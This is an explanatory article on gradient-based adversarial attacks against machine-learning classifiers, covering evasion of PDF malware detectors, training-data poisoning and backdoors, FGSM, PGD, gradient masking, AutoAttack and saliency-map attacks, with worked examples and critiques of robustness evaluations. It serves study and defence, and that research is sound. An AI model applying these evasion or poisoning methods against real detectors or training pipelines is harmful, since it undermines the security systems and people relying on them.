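# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on test inputs and on training data

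## Background: models, gradients and the two points of attack

In a gradient-based adversarial attack, the attacker uses derivatives to choose changes to data that cause a machine-learning model to make mistakes. The attacker can change either an input to a trained model, such as a malicious file that a virus scanner will check, which is called *evasion*, or the data from which the model learns, which is called *poisoning*. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Much of the field's early work concerned spam filters and malware detectors, which spammers and malware writers have an obvious reason to defeat.

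### A classifier with four features

Consider a program that sorts PDF files into malicious and legitimate by counting how often four keywords occur in the file: say /JavaScript, /EmbeddedFile, /Comment and /PageLayout. The counts are the file's *features*, and together they form a vector x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). The program multiplies each count by a weight and adds a constant:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

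If the score g(x) is zero or more, the output is "malicious" (label y = +1); if it is negative, the output is "legitimate" (y = −1). The weights and the constant b are the model's *parameters*. With weights (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) and b = 0, a file with counts (2, 1, 1, 0) scores 2, so the model labels it malicious. These numbers are invented. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked PDF detectors that use keyword counts in the same way, but with about 100 keywords instead of four.

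The parameters come from *training*. A developer collects files with known labels and picks a *loss*, a number that is small when the score agrees with the label by a wide margin and large when it disagrees. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·g(x))). For the file above, it is about 0.13 if the file is malicious and about 2.13 if it is not. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the collected files, usually with an added term that keeps the weights small. The standard procedure is gradient descent, which computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

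But the loss depends on the data as well as on the parameters, so it has a second gradient. For the logistic loss the two look almost alike:

- with respect to the weights: −y·s·x
- with respect to the features: −y·s·w

Here s = 1/(1 + e^(y·g(x))), which is near 0 when the model is confidently right and near 1 when it is confidently wrong. The developer keeps x fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss. An attacker facing the trained model can't change w, so they use the gradient with respect to the features (the *input gradient*) to raise the loss. For the example file the input gradient is roughly (−0.12, −0.06, +0.06, +0.12), so removing scripts or adding page-layout entries raises the loss fastest. The gradient's direction is the same for every file of a given class in a linear model like this one, but in a neural network it varies from input to input and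 is computed with the chain rule.

### Fixed parameters or fitted parameters

Evasion attacks a model whose parameters stay fixed, while poisoning alters the data to which a learner fits the parameters.

Evasion leaves the model's weights w fixed, so altering one file does not change the score of any other. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) treat w as a constant and write the attacker's problem as a search for the altered input x′ with the highest loss under the true label. The altered input must stay within a distance ε of the original x, and each feature must stay within lower and upper bounds. If the attacker adds three /PageLayout keywords to the example file, its score falls from 2 to −1 and the file passes as legitimate. The altered file is an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly so that a given trained model misclassifies it.

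Poisoning changes the model's parameters through its training data. Suppose the attacker slips the unaltered file (2, 1, 1, 0) into the training set under the label "legitimate". One descent step of size 0.1 on that file alone moves the weights to about (0.82, 0.41, −0.59, −1) and the constant to about −0.09. A different malicious file with counts (3, 0, 0, 1), which the attacker has not touched, now scores about 1.4 instead of 2. In real training, the correctly labelled files partly counteract this change, so a single bad point usually does less harm. To find the most harmful point, the attacker therefore has to work out how the final parameters respond to each of that point's features. The derivative that includes this response is called the *hypergradient*, and the attacker's problem is *bilevel*, meaning that it has one optimisation inside another. Demontis and colleagues give this as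 the reason poisoning attacks are harder to derive than evasion attacks.

Some older papers use the words *causative* for attacks that reach the training data and *exploratory* for attacks that only exploit the finished classifier.

### Goals, knowledge and permitted changes

Whether a model's parameters are fixed or still being trained does not determine what the attacker wants, knows or may change. It is easy to confuse these four questions when discussing the attacks.

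Attacks are usually divided by goal into those that harm a system for everybody and those that cause particular errors while the system otherwise works. *Availability poisoning* lowers a model's accuracy on test data in general. *Targeted poisoning* changes its answer on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest correct, and a *backdoor* changes its answer only when the input carries a chosen trigger. In work on evasion, however, "targeted" describes an attack that aims at one particular wrong class. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, avoids the clash by calling such attacks *error-specific* and those in which any wrong class will do *error-generic*. An attack can also harm a system for everybody without poisoning it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology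 (NIST), lists energy-latency attacks, which degrade a deployed model's service by increasing its computing time and energy use without changing its parameters.

Demontis and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge of the target into four parts: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm with its objective, and the trained parameters. A *white-box* attacker knows all four. A *black-box* attacker doesn't know the target's parameters and commonly trains a *surrogate model* on similar data, then uses its gradients to craft the attack. An attack *transfers* if it also works on the target. Definitions of black-box access differ, however. The attacker in Demontis and colleagues' black-box setting cannot query the target, whereas Vassilev and colleagues allow queries, so two "black-box" success rates may rest on quite different assumptions. Attacks on test inputs and attacks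 on training data also require different knowledge. The finished parameters are enough to compute an input gradient but not a hypergradient, which depends on how the learner would respond to new data. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assumed that the attacker knows the training set, conceded that this is generally unrealistic, and suggested using a surrogate set from the same distribution instead.

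The permitted change is usually a *perturbation budget*, a limit on the size of the change under some *norm*. Four norms recur in this literature, and they can rank the same two changes differently. Both changes in the table take the example file's score from 2 to −1:

| Change to the four counts | l∞: largest single entry | l2: Euclidean length | l1: sum of absolute entries | l0: features changed |
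|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1, +1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, +3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An l∞ budget of 1 allows only the change spread over all four features, while an l0 budget of 1 allows only the change concentrated in one feature. (l0 is usually called a norm, but it is strictly a count.) On images, l∞ and l2 budgets tend to produce faint changes to every pixel, and an l1 budget produces something like salt-and-pepper noise. Among the best-known gradient attacks, gradient-sign methods change every feature a little, and saliency-map methods change a few features a lot.

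Norms don't capture many of the practical limits on an attack. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one without corrupting the file is hard, so the spread-out change in the table, which includes two deletions, would probably fail on a real file whatever its l∞ size. Poisoning attacks are also limited by how many points the attacker can insert and who labels them. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of attackers who can submit malware samples to a threat-intelligence platform but can't choose the labels, which come from anti-virus signatures. Such attackers have to use *clean-label poisoning*, in which every altered training point keeps the label a human would give it.

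### Early attacks

Both kinds of attack began without gradients or deep networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples to 2004, when they were used against linear spam filters. They date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to poison the training data of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary so as to leave a wide margin between two classes. The attacker copies a training point from one class, gives it the other class's label, and then changes its features step by step in the direction that raises the loss on a separate validation set, recomputing the SVM after each step. They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images. In the runs they show, one attack point raised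 the classification error from between 2 and 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent, well above the error from flipping the label alone. The training sets held only 100 digits, so one image was about 1 per cent of the data, and the results varied considerably between repeated runs.

The evasion study by Biggio and colleagues dates from 2013, although the online copy carries a later year. They started from malicious PDFs and used gradient descent to lower the detector's score, only adding keywords. With the detector set to wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of legitimate files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear SVM. The attack kept raising the count of whichever keyword had the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized. When the attack used a surrogate trained on 100 files, labelled by querying the target, its success rates were only slightly lower than with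 full knowledge of the target.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust in the same experiment, largely because the search was failing on many files. The networks' score is nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so for those files the gradient was close to zero and the descent hardly moved. When the attack included a term that drew each file towards regions dense with legitimate ones, it evaded the networks much more often. A low success rate for a gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust unless somebody has checked that the gradient was usable.

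Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest l2 change that produces a chosen wrong label. Biggio and colleagues had instead limited the size of the change and sought the most confident error within that limit, arguing that a file that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop with a slight shift of the threshold. For every network and every sample they studied, Szegedy and colleagues found a change that was hard to see and altered the answer. On MNIST, an average distortion of about 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

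Adversarial examples transferred unevenly between networks. Examples computed on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3 per cent of the time. The rate in the opposite direction was 6.6 per cent. Random noise larger than these distortions fooled neither network, so the size of the distortions alone did not explain the transfer. Still, an attacker using one network as a surrogate for the other would have failed on most inputs.

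The same paper contains an early form of *adversarial training*, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples recomputed against it throughout training. By mixing a constantly renewed pool of such examples into the MNIST training set, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's error on ordinary test digits to below 1.2 per cent, against 1.6 per cent with weight decay alone. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method more practical by introducing a faster way to generate the examples, and also reported lower error on MNIST. Vassilev and colleagues still count adversarial training among the few defences against evasion that have remained effective. In contrast to the early results, however, they report that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and they add that recomputing the examples takes a lot of computation.

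### Where NIST draws the line

The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy separates predictive systems from generative ones. It classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they happen, and treats the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge as separate dimensions. Poisoning attacks happen during training, while attacks on a deployed model include evasion and attempts to extract private information, though the latter do not affect whether the model errs. For predictive systems, this division by stage agrees with the test of whether the model's parameters are fixed or still being fitted in nearly every case that involves altered data.

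The agreement is incomplete because NIST's "poisoning" also includes *model poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the parameters directly, for example by sending corrupted updates to a model that many parties train together. Such an attack doesn't have to change any training data, so there may be no hypergradient to follow. Backdoors also don't fit neatly into one category because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The taxonomy uses "evasion" only for predictive systems. It classifies hostile inputs to generative models, such as chatbots, as direct prompting attacks or prompt injection, even when the attacker finds those inputs with a gradient.

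## Gradient-sign attacks: a small change to every feature

The input gradient gives the slope of the loss along each feature. How much an attacker should change each feature depends on the norm that limits the change. An l∞ limit caps each feature separately, so the attacker does best to change every feature by the full amount allowed. The simplest attack of this kind computes the gradient only once.

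### The best change under each norm

Let v = (v₁, …, vₙ) be the input gradient at x, and let δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) be the change the attacker makes. If the change is small, the loss is roughly linear in it:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + … + vₙδₙ

The attacker can't alter ℓ(x), so the task is to make the rest of the sum as large as the budget ε allows. Demontis and colleagues give the solution for three norms, leaving aside the lower and upper bounds on the features:

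- Under l∞, each feature has its own allowance, so each moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss: δ = ε·sign(v). The sign is +1, −1 or 0.
- Under l2, the features move in proportion to their slopes: δ = ε·v/‖v‖₂, where ‖v‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient.
- Under l1, a unit of change buys most on the feature with the steepest slope, so the whole budget goes there and the other features stay as they were.

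In each case, the loss rises by ε times the size of the gradient, measured in the *dual* of the norm that limits the attack. The dual of l∞ is l1, the dual of l1 is l∞, and l2 is its own dual. A model whose loss has a small gradient in each of thousands of features can therefore be very weak against an l∞ attacker, who gains a little from every feature, while an l1 attacker achieves almost nothing.

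Take a linear score with weights (3, −1, 0.5, −2) and an attacker who wants to lower it. The linear approximation is exact here.

| Budget | Best change to the four features | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ of 0.1 | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.65 |
| l2 of 0.2 | (−0.159, +0.053, −0.026, +0.106) | 0.755 |
| l1 of 0.4 | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.2 |

The sign change in the first row has a Euclidean length of 0.2 and a total of 0.4, so it also fits the other two budgets. It lowers the score less than the other two changes do because it changes the feature with weight 0.5 as much as the feature with weight 3. But both of those changes break the 0.1 cap. Under that cap, changing only the first feature lowers the score by 0.3, less than half as much as the sign change does.

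A cap of 0.1 on each feature suits pixels better than keyword counts, which can only change by whole numbers. The l1 solution fits such counts better and resembles the Jacobian-based saliency-map attack.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a "Fast Gradient L∞" method that can be confused with the gradient-sign attack but divides the gradient by its l∞ norm instead of taking signs. In the example above, it would reach the 0.1 cap only on the first feature and lower the score by 0.475.

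### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the l∞ solution to neural networks in 2014 and named the result the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y))

Here ∇ₓℓ(x, y) is the input gradient of the loss for the true label y. The attacker runs the input through the model, computes the loss, and uses the chain rule to get the slope of the loss with respect to each feature. The attacker then takes the sign of each slope, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the input, usually clipping any value that leaves the valid range. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas Szegedy and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for each image.

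Such a crude step can be expected to work because its effect on the score grows with the number of features. If a linear score has n features and its weights have an average magnitude m, the step shifts the score by ε·m·n. In the four-feature example m is 1.625, which gives the 0.65 in the table. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with the same average weight the shift would be about 127, even though no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Random noise of the same size has a much weaker effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

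Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way. Many networks use units that are linear over wide ranges of input because these are easier to train. When networks use curved units, designers tune them so that the units stay mostly in their near-linear range.

With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier, the multi-class version of logistic regression, to 99.9 per cent on MNIST's handwritten digits. At the same ε, a maxout network, a deep network whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15 per cent with ε = 0.1.

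These budgets are large by later standards. A change of 0.25 to every pixel is easy to see, though the paper justifies it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the digits. Most later tests on CIFAR-10 use an ε of 8/255, or about 0.031. The 2014 experiment's 0.1 is not directly comparable because its pixels were rescaled. For one photograph in the paper, an ε of only 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, changed the classification by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

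FGSM is exact for logistic regression because the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. In telling 3s from 7s, it raised a logistic model's error from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Training such a model against FGSM amounts to subtracting ε times the l1 norm of the weights from every example's margin. In the four-feature case, an input needs a margin above 0.65 to be safe from a change of 0.1 to each feature.

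When Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained a maxout network with FGSM, its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with errors of 86.2 per cent for noise of exactly ±ε and 90.4 per cent for noise spread evenly between −ε and +ε. But the 17.9 per cent measures resistance only to a single-step attack, and an attacker can take more steps.

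*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation. A network of rectified linear units, the most common kind, is exactly linear inside each of many small regions of the input space, so researchers can follow a straight line through the space and find where it passes from one region to the next. The paper reports that inputs and their FGSM counterparts lie in different regions, and that FGSM directions cross significantly more regions than random directions do. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems right if the assumption is that the network is exactly linear over the whole step. But a function with many slight bends can still be nearly linear, so the finding doesn't show that the linear approximation is always poor. It does give an attacker a good reason to recompute the gradient along the way.

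### Taking many small steps

If a single feature has a budget of 0.1, and changing it by δ changes the loss by δ − 12.5δ², the slope at the start is positive, so FGSM moves the feature by the full +0.1. That takes it past the peak, and the loss ends up 0.025 lower than it began. An attacker who takes steps of 0.01 and recomputes the slope after each will stop at δ = 0.04, where the loss is 0.02 higher than it began.

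The *basic iterative method* (BIM) applies this idea to all the features at once. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterative version of FGSM to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016, along with a targeted version that aims at a chosen wrong class. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard test of robustness, follows the same procedure and usually starts from a random point:

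1. Start at x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any feature that is now more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model errs or the allotted number of steps runs out.

The fourth step is the "projection" in projected gradient descent (PGD). "Descent" is a misnomer, since the attacker is increasing the loss. For an l2 budget, the attacker moves along the normalised gradient instead of its sign, and shrinks the total change whenever its length exceeds ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the name PGD with or without the random start, while many software libraries list BIM and PGD as separate attacks.

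A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 with α = 2/255. Four steps can then move a feature from its original value to the edge of its allowed range, and the remaining steps can move it back if its slope changes sign. On a linear score, the slopes never change sign, so PGD ends at the same point that FGSM reaches in one step. The random start matters when the loss has several peaks, because climbing from x may reach only a low one. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several starting points and keep any result that the model misclassifies.

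Researchers have also used PGD examples as poisons, although the procedure takes no account of how a learner would respond to them.

PGD has its own weakness, a fixed step size. In the one-feature example, an attacker using steps of 0.03 jumps back and forth between 0.03 and 0.06 and never reaches the peak at 0.04, however many steps they take.

### Gradient masking

Extra steps also don't help if the gradient gives no direction to follow. *Gradient masking* occurs when a model is still easy to fool but its gradients don't lead to the inputs that would fool it. The flat scores of the neural PDF detectors that Biggio and colleagues attacked were an early example.

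A sign attack takes the same step whether the slope is one billionth or one, but it has no direction to follow if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class. The gradient of this loss is a sum of terms weighted by 1 − p and by the probabilities of the wrong classes, and all of these weights approach zero as p approaches 1.

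A model can reach that point without becoming harder to fool. Networks compute their probabilities from raw class scores called *logits*. If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, the second has a probability of about 0.12. Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change the model's decisions, but the second class's probability drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the network's original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which again changes no decision, made the same attack much more successful. An improved version of PGD that still used cross-entropy on the original logits left the network with 79.67 per cent accuracy, barely below its 81.30 per cent on clean images. A combination of attacks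 reduced this to 40.22 per cent. Atzmon and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 43.17 per cent, but anyone who tested the network with cross-entropy alone would have estimated its robustness at nearly twice the true level.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had proposed many defences that seemed strong in their original papers but failed against other researchers' attacks. Croce and Hein attributed much of this to poorly tuned attacks in those papers, and built a test that needs no tuning. They began by fixing two flaws in PGD.

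*Auto-PGD* (APGD) adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At set points, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last check. After each halving, it resumes from the best point it has found.

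The second repair replaces cross-entropy with the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR):

DLR = −(z_true − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

In this formula, z_true is the logit of the true class, z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the other two classes have logits of 3 and 1, the DLR is −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so scaling can't make the gradient vanish. The DLR is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

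Of the two repairs, the new loss (DLR) strengthened the attack more. Across 43 models trained to resist l∞ attacks, average accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD was 54.84 per cent with cross-entropy and 50.47 per cent with DLR. Switching to APGD lowered these figures only to 54.00 and 48.53 per cent.

*AutoAttack* combines four attacks, and counts a model as robust on an input only if all of them fail:

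- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models whose output involves no randomness. In all but one case, it found a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported. The gap was larger than 10 percentage points for 13 models and larger than 30 for 8, and one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25 per cent to zero. For the one exception, it found an accuracy 0.03 points higher than reported, but that model's developers had used far more computation in their attack, which included 180 restarts of PGD. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained on PGD examples, had a comparatively small drop, from a reported 47.04 per cent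 to 44.04.

On MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four. Its random search found adversarial examples that even the improved gradient attacks missed, which is a good reason to include at least one gradient-free attack in any robustness test. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### AttackBench

AutoAttack compares defences under a fixed set of attacks. Comparing attacks is harder because they are designed for different goals. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two measures of robustness, the error rate within a fixed perturbation budget and the smallest change that causes an error. PGD is built for the first and FAB for the second, so a comparison using either measure will favour the attack built for it. Attack papers have also differed in how much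 computation they allow.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under common rules. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks with a fixed budget, such as FGSM and PGD, a search looked for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeded. The benchmark then plots a model's accuracy against ε and compares the curve with that of an ideal attack, assembled by taking the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found for each image. An attack that always matches the ideal scores 100 per cent. (The ideal is only as good as the attacks that went into it, so a perfect score would not prove that no smaller change exists.)

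Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models with an l∞ budget, the targeted version of APGD scored 97.6 per cent, ordinary APGD 97.5 and BIM 94.6. FGSM scored 62.9, among the five worst results. It eventually fooled the models on nearly every image, but it needed larger changes. FGSM used only about 20 backward passes, even with the search over ε, against nearly 1,000 for BIM. The small lead of APGD over BIM suggests that most of the benefit of iteration comes from recomputing the gradient at all.

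Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed by more than that. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 97 per cent under l∞, while the original code scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR. On CIFAR-10 under l1, APGD fell from 90.9 per cent in the original code to about 26 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), another widely used library. By default, ART started the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the allowance before the search could reach smaller budgets. Reports of "PGD" or "APGD" results should therefore also name the library, the loss and the number of restarts.

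Nearly all the top attacks normalise or project the gradient so that its raw size doesn't determine the size of the step. Taking the sign is one way to do this. Many of the best attacks also reduce their step size as they go. Cinà and colleagues tested only image classifiers and only attacks that aim for any wrong answer rather than a specific one, so their ranking may not carry over to malware or other data with stricter limits on what can change.

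### Tests from 2025

FGSM and PGD were still standard tools in 2025, FGSM as the quick baseline and PGD as the more serious test. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran both on five networks, along with DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two iterative methods that look for small changes that fool the network. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The best attack and settings varied with the network, and simpler networks sometimes held up better than complex ones. Some of this variation may come from ART, the library their tool relies on, because Cinà and colleagues had found its DeepFool under l2 and its Carlini–Wagner attack under l∞ to be among the weakest in their benchmark.

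Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, used FGSM and PGD to test a defence that blends the outputs of nine networks, eight of which had first been trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the defence was 91.19 per cent accurate on clean images and 74.76 per cent accurate under FGSM with ε = 0.03. Under PGD with ε = 8/255, 100 steps and three restarts, its accuracy was 64.2 per cent. The two budgets are almost the same, so the single-step test seems to have overstated the defence's robustness by about ten points.

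The number of steps could matter even more. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a rival defence called ADVMoE kept 42.68 per cent accuracy after 50 steps of PGD but only 8.13 per cent after 100 steps with restarts. The restarts probably contributed little, because another 100-step run, for which the paper lists no restarts, gave 8.33 per cent. The paper's figures alone don't explain why accuracy changed so little between 10 and 50 steps and so much between 50 and 100.

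Other figures in the same study suggest that its PGD attack was not working at full strength. Undefended networks kept between 37 and 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 100-step attack with restarts, about as much as Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had kept under AutoAttack at the same budget. A single network trained on PGD examples was also more accurate under 100-step PGD (58.05 per cent) than under FGSM with a slightly smaller budget (41.46 per cent), when the stronger attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much.

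Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that masking does not explain their result, because they computed gradients through the whole system and accuracy fell steadily as the attacks grew stronger. But accuracy under PGD had almost levelled off after 20 steps, which can happen because the attack is stuck or because no adversarial examples remain. An attack with a different loss, or one that uses no gradients, would help distinguish the two. Without such a test, the 64.2 per cent is best treated as an upper limit on the defence's accuracy under attack.

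## Saliency-map attacks: a large change to a few features

An attacker who can alter only a few features (an l0 budget) can't use a gradient-sign step. The attacker must instead choose which features to change, and can change each one as far as its valid range allows. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known gradient method for this, the *Jacobian-based saliency map attack* (JSMA). JSMA resembles the l1 solution of the linearised problem, but it recomputes the slopes after every change and pushes the input towards a wrong class that the attacker picks in advance.

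### The saliency score

FGSM uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each feature, whereas JSMA uses the derivative of every output with respect to every feature. These derivatives form a matrix called the *Jacobian*, which has 7,840 entries for a network that sorts 784-pixel digits into ten classes. Papernot and colleagues compute it layer by layer from the input forward, but one backward pass per class gives the same numbers. Either way, the attacker needs the trained parameters but not the training data.

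Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer with class t. Two numbers describe what happens to the logits when feature i increases:

- αᵢ, the derivative of the target class's logit with respect to feature i
- βᵢ, the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' logits with respect to feature i

The saliency score is αᵢ·|βᵢ| if αᵢ is positive and βᵢ is negative, and zero otherwise. A feature therefore scores only if increasing it raises the target logit and also lowers the other logits taken together. Here is one step with three features:

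| Feature | α: target class | β: other classes, summed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

JSMA picks feature 2 because it lowers the sum of the other classes' logits more than feature 1 does, although feature 1 raises the target logit faster. Feature 3 fails both conditions, but decreasing it would help the attacker. Papernot and colleagues define a second map for decreases, with both conditions reversed, in which feature 3 would score 0.06.

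If the attacker computes the score on the softmax probabilities instead of the logits, βᵢ adds no information to αᵢ. Probabilities sum to one, so any gain for the target class is an equal loss for the other classes combined. That makes βᵢ equal to −αᵢ, and the score is αᵢ² wherever αᵢ is positive. With target derivatives of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, the scores would be 0.16, 0.09 and 0, and JSMA would pick feature 1. Papernot and colleagues used logits because the softmax produces extreme derivatives, and they note that separate conditions on αᵢ and βᵢ make sense only for outputs that don't have a fixed sum.

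### The search over pairs

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pixels in pairs, summing their α values and their β values before applying the conditions. Papernot and colleagues give the example of one pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1 and another with α = −0.5 and β = −6. The first narrowly fails on its own because its β is positive, and the second fails because its α is negative. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which meet both conditions and give a score of about 26.6.

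The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Score every pair of features that are still available.
3. Increase both features of the best pair by a fixed amount θ.
4. Drop any feature that has reached the end of its range.
5. Repeat until the model outputs the target class, the number of changes reaches a limit, or no features remain.

In the main experiment θ was 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so every chosen pixel went straight to white. The search never undoes a change, so a poor early choice stays in the final image.

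Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network, using 30,000 MNIST digits. They tried to make the network classify each image as each of the other nine digits. They limited changes to 14.5 per cent of the 784 pixels, which allowed 56 steps of two pixels each. The attack succeeded in 97.10 per cent of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32. Turning pixels black instead of white succeeded in only 64.7 per cent of 9,000 attempts.

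Ones and sevens were the hardest digits to produce, while zeros, eights and nines were easy, roughly as one would expect from an attack that can only add white strokes. Papernot and colleagues also found that they could estimate the difficulty in advance by counting how many pairs had a score above zero at the first step.

White specks on a black background are easy to see, so the claim that the images remain acceptable depends on people still being able to read them. Online participants read 95.3 per cent of the unaltered digits correctly. They read about 90 per cent correctly when the attack had changed up to about 14 per cent of the pixels, and 71 per cent beyond that. A machine could have detected the altered images easily, because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher than in the originals. Papernot and colleagues caution that this check may not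 work on other data.

### The cost of pairs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A 784-pixel image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs, which a computer can score in well under a second. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the Inception v3 image classifier, has 268,203 features and about 36 billion pairs, and JSMA has to score nearly all of them again at every step. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) estimated the work at 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, which is close to the total when each pair is counted in both orders. They could not run JSMA on ImageNet and recorded it as failing on every image. When they removed the search over pairs, JSMA's success rate fell sharply.

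The softmax version of the attack shouldn't need that search. If the score of a pair is the square of its summed target derivatives, the best pair is always the two features with the largest derivatives, which a computer can find by sorting. Carlini and Wagner listed this version as failing on ImageNet too, but the amount of computation they cite is unavoidable only for the logit version. The softmax version might still fail even if somebody ran it efficiently.

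### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Carlini and Wagner set out to find the smallest change that makes a model answer with a chosen class, under each of three norms. Their starting point is an l2 attack that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

Here f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target logit, and it is zero once the target logit is highest. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. If c is too low, the attack barely changes the image and fails. A value that is too high makes the first steps prioritise reaching any misclassification, so the final change is larger than necessary. The attack searches for the lowest c that works. It also writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises over w, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

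Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did badly because its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows very quickly on the way to an adversarial one, so no single value of c works for the whole path.

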